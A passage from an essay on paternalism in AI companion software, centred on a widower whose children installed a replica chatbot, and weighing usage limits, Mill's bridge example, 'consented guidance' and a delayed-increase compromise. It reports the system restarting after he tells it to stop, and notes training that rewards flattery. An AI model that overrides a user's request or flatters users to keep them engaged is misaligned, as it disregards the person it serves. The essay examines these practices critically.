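Remedies that withhold nothing people ask for are less open to the charge of paternalism. The children's system starts the replica whenever he is alone, and restarts it after he has told it to stop. Ending both practices would remove much of the pressure on him without refusing any request. A company could likewise stop sending messages that tempt lapsed users back, or stop rewarding flattery in training, without denying users anything they had asked for.

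Giving people whatever they ask for isn't neutral either, when getting it changes what they ask for next. If months with an agreeable replica have made his daughter's company seem like hard work, the software has partly caused his request for 16 hours. That weakens the claim that obeying him simply respects his choice, though it doesn't entitle the software to overrule him.

John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, thought it was acceptable to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Once the man knew the danger, the decision was his. On that principle, the software could show the widower each month how many hours he had spent with the replica and how many with other people, and then do as he asked. This would help if he had not noticed the change, but less if he had noticed and no longer minded.

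Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that people should choose their own targets, whether they want an AI that simply follows instructions or one that holds them to their longer-term goals. They call the second option "consented guidance", and distinguish it from experts imposing their own idea of a good life. The widower never had this choice, because his children installed the system and picked its objective.

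If they had asked him before the first conversation, he might have set a limit of six hours a week, which would have given him a welfare of 19.9. But a year later he wants 16 hours. A limit he can lift with one tap won't help on the evenings when he needs it most, while one he can never lift lets his earlier self control his life, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

A delay is a reasonable compromise. He could raise the limit at any time, but the increase would take effect after a fortnight, while a reduction would apply at once. This would protect him from a decision made on a bad evening, and would only slightly inconvenience a man who really is better off with 16 hours. The delay wouldn't help if what he wants changed slowly, because he would still want the extra hours after a fortnight and the software would provide them.
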